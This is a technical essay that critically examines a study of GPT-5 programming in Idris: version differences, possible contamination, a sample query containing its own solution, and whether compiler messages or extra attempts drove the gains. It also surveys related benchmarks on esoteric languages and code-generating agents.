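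Idris 1 and Idris 2 are similar enough for old code to be useful, though the differences can stop a program from compiling. Idris 2's developers call it "mostly backwards compatible", and the Idris project says the code in Brady's textbook, which uses Idris 1, will mostly work in Idris 2 with small changes.

The biggest one, in the developers' view, concerns information that appears in types. A vector's type includes its length, so in Idris 1 a function could take the length directly from the type:

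```
vlen : Vect n a -> Nat
vlen {n} xs = n
```

Idris 2 normally discards such information before the program runs. A programmer who needs the length has to request it in the function's type:

```
vlen : {n : Nat} -> Vect n a -> Nat
vlen xs = n
```

This change probably mattered little on Exercism, since the two exercises in the paper use ordinary lists and strings. Smaller changes were more likely to cause trouble. An Idris 1 file could set the visibility of all its names with a single `%access` line. Idris 2 dropped this line and requires a separate `export` for each name that other modules use. Idris 1 also tried to work out the types of helper functions written under `where`, but Idris 2 requires the programmer to state them.

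A model trained on both versions therefore has a harder task than the repository count suggests, because only some of its examples are in the version it needs, and some of the others lead it to write code that the new compiler rejects. Error messages from the current compiler would help, because they always apply to the right version.

The reference manual GPT-5 was given may have been for the wrong version of Idris. Li and Krishnamachari call it the official documentation but don't say which version it covered, and the Idris project still has manuals for both Idris 1 and Idris 2 online. If GPT-5 was given the Idris 1 manual, some of what it read was wrong, and its score of 34 with the manual understates how much good documentation would help.

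### Public solutions to the exercises

Li and Krishnamachari warn that contamination could undermine their conclusions. If GPT-5's training data included solutions to the Exercism exercises, or code much like them, the model could have recalled answers that it appeared to work out.

Such solutions are public. Exercism keeps its Idris exercises in a GitHub repository that volunteers created in June 2016. According to a copy of the repository's description in Ecosyste.ms's *Exercism Idris Track*, it includes a script that checks that an example solution to every exercise passes the tests, so it must contain a solution to each one. By spring 2024, 17 users had made their own copies of the repository on GitHub.

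It is less clear how many of the 56 solutions were public early enough to enter GPT-5's training data. In spring 2024 the repository was labeled "unmaintained". That July, Exercism's forum had a thread called "Creating an Idris Track" with 89 replies, which suggests that volunteers were rebuilding the collection. Solutions from before then had years to spread to other websites, much longer than newer ones had.

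The low first-try score is good evidence against widespread memorisation. A model that could reproduce the example solutions would have scored well above 39% and would not have begun Bob with a line of Haskell. But GPT-5 may have memorised solutions to some of the 22 exercises it solved. One way to check would be to look up when volunteers added those exercises. If most were old, memorisation would be a more plausible explanation, though older exercises may also be easier.

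The first-try score also doesn't rule out partial recall during the feedback loop. GPT-5 might have remembered the outline of a solution but not the exact names, and the compiler's messages could have helped it fill in the rest. An observer could not distinguish this from GPT-5 repairing a program it had never seen.

Part of the gap between GPT-5's 90% in Python and 39% in Idris may also come from contamination. Solutions to the same exercises are far more common in Python, so remembering particular answers probably raised its Python score more than its Idris score.

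Li and Krishnamachari propose three remedies for future experiments. Researchers could write new exercises, use exercises published after a developer had collected its training data, or disguise existing ones by changing the names and rewording the instructions. The third takes the least work. A version of Accumulate with a new function name and description would be no harder for a programmer who understood the exercise, but a model that relied on memorised solutions would be less likely to reproduce the right one. Its training data would still include many ways to apply an operation to a list, so disguised exercises can test whether a model memorised answers but not how well it solves unfamiliar problems.

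### The answer in the sample query

GPT-5 didn't need to remember anything to solve Accumulate, because Li's query contained the answer. The query told GPT-5 to write code that fits a template and to continue below it. The template begins with the module's name and the type of the function, which takes an operation and a list and returns a new list. The next line returns an empty list when given one, and the last line handles every other list:

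```
accumulate f (x :: xs) = f x :: accumulate f xs
```

This function applies the operation to the first item, then handles the rest of the list the same way. It is complete and follows the instruction not to use a ready-made function, so GPT-5 only had to copy it.

A starting file should not contain this much. Exercism's *The config.json*, a guide for volunteers who maintain exercises, lists the unfinished file for students separately from the example solution. An unfinished file for Accumulate would normally give the function's type and leave the rest blank, perhaps with a named gap such as `?accumulate_rhs`.

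Several details suggest that most queries did not include a solution. GPT-5 failed 34 exercises on the first try, including Bob, which would be strange if it had been given working code each time. Li and Krishnamachari also list "unfilled holes" (named gaps in Idris code) among the errors in the first-try programs. GPT-5 may have created these holes itself or left them in from the starting files.

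The procedure in the paper may explain the printed query. Li saved each of GPT-5's answers in the file that had held the starting lines. If she rebuilt the queries later, perhaps to produce an example for the paper, her program would have copied GPT-5's finished solution into the query as if it were the template. In that case, the original query for Accumulate would not have contained the solution. Alternatively, a volunteer may have put the solution in the starting file by mistake, and GPT-5 would have had it from the start.

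If Accumulate was the only exercise affected, the error hardly matters. Without it, GPT-5's first-try score would be 21 of 55, or 38%. If more queries contained solutions, the effect would be larger. Suppose that s exercises came with a working answer and that GPT-5 solved all of them. Leaving them out gives these scores:

```
first try:      (22 − s) / (56 − s)
feedback loop:  (54 − s) / (56 − s)
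```

With ten such exercises, the first-try score would fall to 12 of 46, or 26%, while the loop's score would remain at 96%. Leaked solutions would therefore make GPT-5 look better at Idris on its first try than it was, and make the gain from feedback look smaller. The same mistake in the Python and Erlang queries would have raised those scores too.

This doubt applies much less to the 32 exercises that GPT-5 failed at first and then solved with the loop. If their original queries had contained working solutions, GPT-5 would almost certainly have passed on the first try. If Li rebuilt the queries from the saved files before starting the loop, the supposed templates for those exercises would have contained GPT-5's own failed programs.

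## Whether the compiler's messages or the extra attempts made the difference

In the loop, GPT-5 solved 32 exercises that it had failed on the first try. Li and Krishnamachari credit this mainly to the compiler's messages, which they call "the dominant learning signal driving improvements". But the loop also gave GPT-5 up to 20 attempts at each exercise, and a model given that many attempts will sometimes solve an exercise it failed at first, whatever feedback it gets.

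### The case for the compiler

The compiler's messages could plausibly have made the difference, because most of GPT-5's first-try errors involved names, which a compiler message can pinpoint. The manuals couldn't be used this way because GPT-5 had them before it made any errors. The scores fit this explanation, since GPT-5 solved 34 exercises with the reference manual and 54 with the compiler feedback loop.

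The list of common errors shows that compiler messages could have helped, but not how much they did. A model may also avoid repeating a mistake such as a wrong name just by starting again.

Li and Krishnamachari also point out that most rounds on the difficult exercises dealt with compiler errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a round counts as a compiler fix whenever the program fails to compile. Most rounds could have fallen into that category even if GPT-5 had ignored every message and written a new program each time.

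The order of the rounds is more informative. The exercises that took longest reportedly went through a long series of compiler fixes, then a short series of test fixes. If GPT-5 had written a new program each time, it would often have gone from a version that compiled back to one that didn't. The lasting switch from compiler errors to test failures suggests that it was building on its earlier work. To do that, it needed its previous program in the prompt, but not necessarily the compiler's messages.

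Their remaining evidence is that the exercises needing the most rounds were mostly ones that only the loop solved. The limits on the other methods could produce this pattern by themselves. A method that stops after five rounds will fail on an exercise that needs 15, even with perfect messages. The line they fitted to rounds and program length starts at 5.37 rounds for a program of zero length, so the average exercise in that data took more rounds than any other method allowed.

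### What else differed between the methods

The loop differed from the other methods in several ways at once.

| Method | What GPT-5 received | New answers allowed | Solved, of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercism's messages | The website's response to the failed program | 1 or 5 | 27 |
| Manual of GPT-5's own errors | Passages related to the exercise | 1 | 30 |
| Idris reference manual | Passages related to the exercise | 1 | 34 |
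| Compiler and test loop | Compiler messages, then output from the local tests | 20 | 54 |

To separate these factors, Li would have needed runs that change one of them at a time. The most important missing run is resampling, in which GPT-5 gives 20 fresh answers to each failed exercise without feedback. For 34 failed exercises, this would have taken at most 680 queries, the same limit as the loop. Another missing run would have continued with Exercism's messages for 20 rounds, so that only the source of the feedback differed.

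The loop included a little resampling, because GPT-5 began its retry of each failed exercise by writing a new program. If that program worked, GPT-5 had solved the exercise without feedback.

Li also ran each method only once. Some of the 34 failures were probably bad luck, and a second run of the first-try test would have produced a somewhat different list.

She also did not try the loop in Python or Erlang, so GPT-5's score of 96% in Idris, where it had up to 20 corrections, is not comparable with its 90% in Python, where it had none. GPT-5 failed five exercises in Python and 12 in Erlang. If the loop had fixed the same share of those failures as it did in Idris (32 of 34), both scores would have risen to between 98% and 100%. The share might well have been lower in Python, where all five failures were wrong answers rather than compiler errors.

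### What 20 attempts can do

Suppose that GPT-5 has a probability p of solving a certain exercise with a fresh answer, and that each answer is independent of the others. One answer fails with probability 1 − p, and 20 in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^20. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − p)^20
```

Even small values of p give a high score. The last column of the table applies each value to all 34 exercises that GPT-5 failed on the first try.

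| Chance per answer (p) | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 20 | Expected solutions among 34, with 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 18% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 64% | 22 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 88% | 30 |
| 0.15 | 56% | 96% | 33 |

GPT-5 would have needed about a 13% chance of success per answer on each exercise to match the loop's 32 solutions. It solved 39% of the whole set on its first try, so it might plausibly have had that chance on some of the exercises it failed. It is unlikely to have had it on nearly all of them, because they include the exercises it found hardest.

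The answer depends largely on whether GPT-5 made the same mistakes every time. If it wrote Haskell guards in every attempt at Bob, all 20 fresh answers would have contained them, and p would have been close to zero. If it sometimes wrote `if` and `else` instead, a fresh answer could have avoided the error by chance. A single answer per exercise isn't enough to tell which was the case.

The result with Exercism's messages is the best evidence in the paper that extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. One round brought the total to 27, which left 29 exercises unsolved. Up to four further rounds on each of those, or 116 more attempts, solved none of them. If each attempt had independently had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 116 failures would have been about 0.3%.

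If the average chance of success per attempt had been above about 2.5%, 116 straight failures would have been less than 5% likely, so 2.5% is a rough upper limit. At that rate, 20 attempts at each exercise would solve about 12 of the 29 on average, and fewer if the chance varied between exercises. The loop solved at least 27.

But this calculation treats a repair attempt as equivalent to a fresh answer. In the rounds with Exercism's messages, GPT-5 was trying to correct a program that had already failed, and it may have kept writing much the same program. If so, 116 failed repairs would be weak evidence of how 116 fresh answers would have done. The stalled score is some evidence against the idea that any 20 attempts would have been enough, but it can't replace the missing run.

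### What Exercism's messages contained

The comparison also depends on the feedback GPT-5 received in those five rounds. If Exercism was already returning compiler messages, this method and the loop were much more alike than the paper suggests by contrasting failed tests with compiler errors.

Exercism checks submitted programs with a test runner, and each language on the site has its own. Exercism's *Upgrade to version 2 spec*, a request to the maintainers of one runner, describes two types. A version 1 runner detects only whether all the tests passed, and returns any text that appeared on the console, where programmers see a program's output. A version 2 runner reports on each test separately. The site's instructions for Idris tell users to run `pack test`, which has to compile the program before testing it. If the Idris runner is version 1 and also uses `pack test`, its console output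 for a program that doesn't compile would normally include the compiler's messages.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Docs.rs' *mini_exercism 8.0.1* documents a software library for communicating with the website. The library has a separate status for submissions whose tests did not run because of an error, such as a compiler error. In Roc's *Stream* (2024), a discussion among developers of the Roc language, Aurélien Geron notes that a runner may return one large output message instead of dividing it by test. When a user reported in Exercism's *Elixir test runner failure* that all Elixir programs that failed to compile now produced the same unhelpful error, the maintainers treated this as a fault and reversed a recent change. These are general rules and examples from other languages, so the Idris runner could still have behaved differently.

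The strongest clue is the paper's count of first-try errors, which includes both compiler errors and messages from the Exercism platform. GPT-5's first-try programs went to Exercism for checking, and the loop with the local compiler came later. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of message came from the website. Li could also have compiled the first-try programs on her own computer to collect the errors, but the description of the method includes no such step.

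Because it is unclear what Exercism returned after a failed attempt, the paper's best comparison can be read in two ways. If Exercism returned only a notice of failure, then GPT-5 stalled without compiler messages and succeeded with them, as the authors argue. If it returned the compiler's text, then GPT-5 had those messages for five rounds and made no progress after the first. The loop's advantage would then have to come from something else, such as the additional rounds, fuller messages or output from the local tests.

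More rounds could matter a great deal even with the same messages, because fixing a syntax error can reveal errors in names and types. Still, the Bob exercise took only five rounds in the loop, so if the messages were equally good, it would be odd for no other exercise to be solved between the second and fifth rounds. The prompts may have differed in ways that the paper leaves out. It includes no correction prompt from either method, so readers cannot check whether both gave the model the whole message and the failed program.

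### Repair and resampling in other experiments

Programs that repair code from compiler messages are older than today's language models. Li and Krishnamachari cite DrRepair, a 2020 system that linked the names in a program to the compiler's error messages to find a fix. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answer, with no change to its weights. Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to code in Self-Debugging, where the feedback could include error messages, the model's own explanation of the program, or test results.

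Olausson and colleagues then asked whether a model does better by repairing its code or by spending the same effort on fresh answers. Arimbur (2026) recounts in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* that they found repair helped GPT-4 substantially, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. Once they counted the effort spent on feedback, repair was often no better than generating fresh answers.

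Arimbur repeated the comparison with newer models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each model had either five attempts with error messages (repair) or five independent answers (resampling). Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four, solved 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with resampling. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout both did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%, and 89.6% against 86.0%). Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Repair also used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

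These differences are small, amounting to four problems for Llama 3.3 70B. The models also always chose their most probable continuation when repairing, but sampled more randomly when producing fresh answers. The results suggest that stronger models make better use of error messages, which would favour repair for GPT-5, but they don't isolate the effect of the messages.

That requires a further control, like a placebo in medical research. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model for programming, up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks. In one condition, the model received only the task again. In the placebo condition, it saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. A third condition added the input that caused the failure, the expected result and the actual result. A fourth also told the model to diagnose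 the fault in words before rewriting the program. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model size | Fresh answers | Failed program and bare notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

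Resampling was best for the two smaller models and nearly tied with the best method for the largest. The test output made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice at any model size. Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to stay close to it. In the repair conditions, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh answers.

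The study also shows that the measured benefit of feedback depends on the comparison. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try, and test output with eight retries seems to add 12.2 percentage points to that. But the same method scores 6.1 points lower than eight fresh answers. Li makes the first kind of comparison, between the loop and a single answer.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) focused on problems that models rarely solve by luck. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights on the 290 combinations of model and Python task in which eight earlier answers had all failed. Each method then had four more attempts per combination. Showing the model only its failed program led to 8 solutions, and adding generic advice led to 11. Adding facts from running the program led to 26, as did asking for fresh answers.

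So the content of the feedback did matter in this experiment, unlike in Verma's, but it only made up for the harm of showing the model its failed program. İşcan cautions that a tie doesn't prove the two methods equivalent, and that the advantage of real facts over generic advice reversed in a small additional sample.

These findings don't transfer directly to GPT-5, which is far more capable than any model in the two placebo studies. Verma found that anchoring did less harm when first attempts were better. A model that first solved 20% of the tasks lost 13.8 percentage points when it saw its failed program, while one that first solved 71% lost only 1.9. GPT-5's first-try score of 39% in Idris would put it closer to the weaker model. But that score is a crude measure of how useful its failed programs were. Many of them seem to have used the right method with the wrong names, which would make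 them good starting points for repair.

The kind of error matters too. The test output in Verma's study showed that an answer was wrong but not where the fault was. Arimbur found that models eventually repaired about 77% of failures that began with an undefined name and about 66% of those that began with a syntax error, but only about 45% of those that began with a wrong answer. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes FLARE, a system that predicts which lines of a failed program are likely to be faulty, because test failures alone are too vague to guide a repair. An Idris compiler message already gives a line number. Since undefined and ambiguous names made up two thirds of GPT-5's compiler errors, Idris is close to the best case for learning from a message. However, Arimbur didn't compare these repair rates with results from fresh answers, and a model might also correct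 a wrong name by starting again.

Together with the 116 failed attempts, this makes it likely that compiler messages accounted for a substantial part of the gain in Idris. Calling their role "dominant" would require knowing how many of the 32 exercises GPT-5 would have solved without them.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would give GPT-5 the same number of attempts in every condition and change only what it reads between them. Five conditions would be enough:

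| Condition | What GPT-5 receives after a failure, besides the exercise |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers | Nothing |
| Bare notice | Its last program and a statement that it failed |
| Exercism's messages | Its last program and the website's full response |
| Compiler messages | Its last program and any compiler errors, but only a bare notice if a test fails |
| Full loop | Its last program, any compiler errors and any test output |

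Each run would begin with one new answer to each of the 56 exercises. Every condition would then continue from the same failures, with up to 20 more answers per exercise and the same model settings. The same tests would decide when to stop in every condition, including the one with fresh answers. Otherwise the loop would have the advantage of stopping as soon as an answer passed. If the researchers recorded the result after every answer, as Verma did, they could compare the methods at any limit from one attempt to 20. They should also record the number of tokens, because long error messages add tokens to each round and GPT-5 may reason for longer about some prompts than others.

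Ten runs would show how much the scores vary by chance. With about 34 failures per run, five conditions, and up to 20 answers per failure in each condition, the experiment would take at most about 34,000 answers. It would take fewer in practice because GPT-5 would stop at its first success.

Repeated runs can't make up for having only 34 exercises, which limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. McNemar's test, which Verma and İşcan both use, compares two methods by counting only the exercises that one solved and the other did not. If the methods were equally good, each such exercise would be like a coin toss. Six that all favoured the loop would meet the usual 5% standard, since the probability of six tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. With five, the probability is about 6%, which is too high. So if the loop again solved 32 of 34, fresh answers would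 have to solve 26 or fewer for a single run to show a clear difference.

A score near 32 for fresh answers would mean that the extra attempts explain most of the gain. If fresh answers did poorly but the bare notice did well, GPT-5 would have benefited mainly from revising its own program. If the paper's explanation is right, both would score low and compiler messages would bring a large improvement. The condition with Exercism's messages would show whether the website's response was already enough when GPT-5 had 20 rounds instead of five. Running the fresh answers and the full loop in Python and Erlang too would show how much of the gap between the languages remains when GPT-5 has the same help in each.

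## What happens in other unfamiliar languages

Idris was well suited to a feedback loop because it resembles Haskell, most of the exercises have familiar solutions, and the compiler could pinpoint most of GPT-5's errors. In 2026 two groups of researchers tested models on languages that lack some or all of these advantages. In the strangest languages, error messages barely helped when the models had to write every program directly, but the best model solved almost every problem once the models could also write and run helper programs.

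### Five languages designed to be strange

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave models 80 short problems to solve in five esoteric languages, which people designed as puzzles or jokes:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark.
- A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it up, down, left or right.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Edwin Brady, who later designed Idris, created the language with Chris Morris in 2003.
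- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the scripts of plays, and the characters' dialogue does the calculating.

The problems come in four difficulty levels, with 20 problems in each. The easiest include adding two integers and reversing a string. One of the hardest is finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list.

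The paper has two versions, the original from March 2026 and a May revision with repository counts. In the revised version, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, the best score was 9 of 80 (11.2%), and no model solved a problem outside the easiest 20.

The models started with more help than GPT-5 had in Idris, because each prompt described the language and gave examples. In the feedback condition, the researchers' software ran the model's program on six tests, then returned the program to the model with each test's input, the expected and actual outputs, and any error message. The model had up to five rounds to correct the program. The same six tests determined the score, so the feedback on the first attempt included every output the program had to produce.

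The table gives scores from the revised version, as problems solved out of 80.

| Model | Brainfuck, first try | Brainfuck, with feedback | Befunge-98, first try | Befunge-98, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 failed 78 Brainfuck problems on its first try, and feedback raised its score by three problems. In Idris, GPT-5 solved 32 of its 34 failures in the 20-round loop. Part of this difference comes from the number of rounds. With only five rounds and Exercism's messages, GPT-5 solved 5 of its 34 Idris failures (15%). The gains from feedback were 4% of the failures in Brainfuck and 9% in Befunge-98.

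It is unclear which OpenAI model produced these scores. The original version attributes them to GPT-5.2, but the revision lists the same eight scores, covering two languages and four methods, for GPT-5.4. Two different models would be very unlikely to match on all eight by chance, especially since the revision also reports a different randomness setting. The scores are good evidence of what a leading model could do in early 2026, but not of what GPT-5.4 in particular could do.

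### A small program in Brainfuck

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. At any moment it can read or change only the cell under its pointer. The following program adds two numbers:

```
,>,<[->+<]>.
```

| Part | Effect |
|---|---|
| `,` | Read one character into the first cell |
| `>,` | Move right and read the next character into the second cell |
| `<` | Move back to the first cell |
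| `[->+<]` | Until the first cell reaches zero, take 1 from it and add 1 to the second |
| `>.` | Move to the second cell and print it as a character |

If a user types 23, the program prints the letter e instead of 5, because Brainfuck reads each character as its numeric code. The codes for 2 and 3 are 50 and 51, which add up to 101, the code for e. To print 5, the program has to subtract 48 first, which takes 48 minus signs in a row or another loop.

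Even then it works only for single digits whose sum is below ten. The benchmark's version of the problem includes negative numbers and a sum of 1,000, which doesn't fit in a cell. A full solution has to store each digit in its own cell, carry from one to the next, and handle signs. In Befunge-98, `&&+.@` reads two integers of ordinary size, adds them and prints the result, followed by an unwanted space.

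### Feedback compared with fresh answers

Sharma and Chopra also tested resampling, which the Idris experiment did not. In the revised version of their paper, each model answered every problem eight times from scratch, without feedback, and in three of the five languages no model solved any problem. The original version includes scores with feedback for all five languages, and only Whitespace stayed at zero.

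A first answer with up to five corrections seems to have done slightly better than eight fresh answers, but chance could easily account for the differences, since even with feedback no model solved more than one problem in Unlambda or two in Shakespeare. More clearly, neither method came close to what the loop achieved in Idris.

Other kinds of help also did little. Including three worked examples in the prompt brought no statistically significant improvement. Adding a second model that read the test results and explained the errors in words didn't bring one either, although it doubled the number of queries per round.

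### Likeness to known languages

The amount of public code does not explain why feedback worked so much better in Idris than in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra found 2,028 GitHub projects tagged with Brainfuck, and Li and Krishnamachari counted 2,275 Idris repositories. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the Brainfuck count misses many untagged projects and probably includes some Brainfuck interpreters written in other languages. Still, neither language has nearly as much public code as Erlang, let alone Python.

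Scarcity doesn't explain the differences among the unfamiliar languages either. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a standard collection of public code has roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files and one Befunge-98 file for every million. Yet when they had feedback, four of the five models solved more problems in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck.

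A better explanation is that GPT-5 could write most of an Idris program from what it had learned of Haskell, while almost nothing about the structure of a Haskell or Python program carries over to Brainfuck. The errors also differed. Brainfuck has no names to get wrong, and its main grammatical rule is that brackets must match. In the revised version's analysis of three models, only 12% to 20% of first-try Brainfuck programs failed to compile, while 55% to 65% ran and gave wrong answers. The interpreter could show that the output was wrong but not which symbol caused the error.

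Between 88% and 100% of the programs the models wrote in Whitespace and Unlambda failed to compile, and feedback fixed almost none of them. In Whitespace, the models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when the prompt prohibited it. Error messages evidently do little to help a model that can't write something close to a valid program.

Another possible cause is that these languages are laborious to use. Even someone who knew Brainfuck perfectly would have to keep track of dozens of unnamed memory cells. Sharma and Chopra reject difficulty as the main cause, pointing out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and discovered new mathematics. That argument is weak because finding a proof and keeping track of cells are difficult in different ways, and a model could be much better at the first. They tested the question more directly in their next experiment.

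### The same problems with files and a command line

In June 2026 Sharma and colleagues gave the problems to six coding agents, which are models combined with software that lets them edit files and run commands over many steps. The team left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in a fixed order, with a short reference card for the language. It could run its programs as often as it liked on inputs it made up. It could then submit a program to six hidden tests, up to three times per problem. After each submission it learned how well it had done, but not the tests' inputs or expected outputs. Files carried over between problems, so an agent could reuse earlier work, whereas GPT-5 started each Idris exercise from nothing.

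The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
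| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4 failed one problem out of 320. In Whitespace, where no model in the earlier experiment had solved any problems, three agents solved all 80. The researchers ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the highest and lowest scores for any combination never differed by more than two problems.

The paper reports a score of 11.3% for Kimi K2.5, but its list of technical settings gives the identifier `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an older model. The score may therefore belong to that model.

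The same agents score much closer together on ordinary programming tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real bugs in Python projects, their scores ranged from 73.0% to 79.6%, and Kimi K2.5 was within two points of GPT-5.4. An agent's score in a familiar language is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do in an unfamiliar one.

Tools alone did not produce the high scores. The original EsoLang-Bench paper had already tested two agents that could run the interpreter, and the better one, OpenAI's Codex, solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. The June experiment used both newer models and different rules, so its results can't show how much each change contributed.

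It is also unclear how much code in these languages was in the agents' training data. All six models were released before or around the time the benchmark appeared, so its particular tests are unlikely to have been in that data. But many of the problems are standard, and Brainfuck solutions to some of them have been public for years. Sharma and colleagues therefore claim only that public code in these languages is rare.

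### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. The instructions didn't suggest this technique, which programmers call metaprogramming.

On the fourth problem, adding two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, and the program failed the hidden tests. It then switched to writing a Python generator, which produced a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters that passed all six tests.

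The following Python code is a much simplified generator of the kind that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote:

```
class BF:
    code, pointer = "", 0

    def go(self, cell):
        self.code += ">" * (cell - self.pointer)
        self.code += "<" * (self.pointer - cell)
        self.pointer = cell

    def move(self, source, target):
        self.go(source); self.code += "[-"
        self.go(target); self.code += "+"
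        self.go(source); self.code += "]"
```

The function `go` tracks the pointer's position and adds the right number of arrows to reach another cell. The function `move` uses `go` to transfer a number between cells. Calling `move(0, 1)` produces `[->+<]`, the loop from the addition program above. Calling `move(0, 40)` produces the same loop with 40 arrows in each direction, which a model writing by hand could easily miscount.

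With a few dozen such functions, an agent can name cells, store numbers one digit per cell, and build addition out of smaller steps. If a test fails, it corrects the Python and regenerates the Brainfuck. Opus 4.6 saved its functions in a file and reused them for later problems, including multiplication. The generated multiplication program was 27,631 characters long.

Before attempting the first problem in Whitespace, Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line Python program that translated named instructions, such as "push" and "add", into spaces, tabs and line breaks. The model no longer had to write the invisible characters itself, which probably explains much of the jump from zero to 100%.

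### What happened when the researchers banned generators

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues told Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to write code in the strange languages directly. They also tried requiring the models to use a generator written in a particular language. The table gives Brainfuck problems solved out of 80.

| How the agent produced Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
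|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Written directly | 27 | 29 |

Both agents solved fewer than half as many problems when they had to write Brainfuck themselves instead of writing a program to generate it, and their scores in Befunge-98 also fell sharply. The choice of language for the generator program mattered much less, so the advantage of using one did not depend on Python.

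The ban probably exaggerates the effect. To enforce it, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which agents had used to run the interpreter in the main experiment. According to the paper, everything else stayed the same, but losing the command line may also have made it harder for the agents to test their programs, which could account for some of the lost solutions.

When banned from using generators, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the code directly, whereas the revised EsoLang-Bench paper reports only five for it after five rounds of feedback. Generators therefore account for only part of the improvement. The rest could come from a longer session or files that persist between problems, or a weaker model may have produced the earlier score.

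These results change how we should interpret the first EsoLang-Bench scores. Sharma and Chopra had concluded that models fail in these languages because the languages are outside their training data. Three months later, agents built on models from the same period solved most of the problems without further training on the languages. The models evidently knew the rules of Brainfuck well enough, or could learn them from a reference card. Much of the difficulty was in writing long programs with such simple commands.

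### Advice, working code and more attempts

The researchers then tried teaching the strong agents' method to weaker ones. In one group of runs, they gave the weaker agents written advice, such as to build a generator, store numbers digit by digit and never patch the generated code by hand. In another, they gave them the same advice and a small Python library for building generators, which contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

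| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference. With the code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and overtook it in Befunge-98. The two middling agents could use a generator library but had not managed to build a reliable one. Haiku 4.5 couldn't use one even when it was supplied.

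Sharma and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could run its programs on each problem, from three times to no limit. Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit rose, but Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 solved about as few problems with unlimited runs as with three.

This bears on whether GPT-5 succeeded in Idris because of the compiler's messages or the number of attempts. Neither was enough for these agents without a workable way of writing the program. In Idris, GPT-5 started with one because it knew Haskell.

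### A language with no public code

Brainfuck and Idris both appear on the internet, so experiments with them can't rule out that a model has seen a fair amount of either. Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Syntax Without Semantics* by inventing a language, PyLang. It looks like JavaScript but lacks many conveniences, including `for` loops and a standard library, so programs must include their own code for tasks such as sorting a list or turning text into a number.

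The team, from Amazon Web Services, used 352 problems, mostly from the competition site Codeforces. The models had one attempt at each problem and saw no error messages, so their scores are the same kind of measure as GPT-5's first-try score in Idris. However, the prompts included the complete PyLang interpreter, which defines what the language allows. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as the researchers gave it more help.

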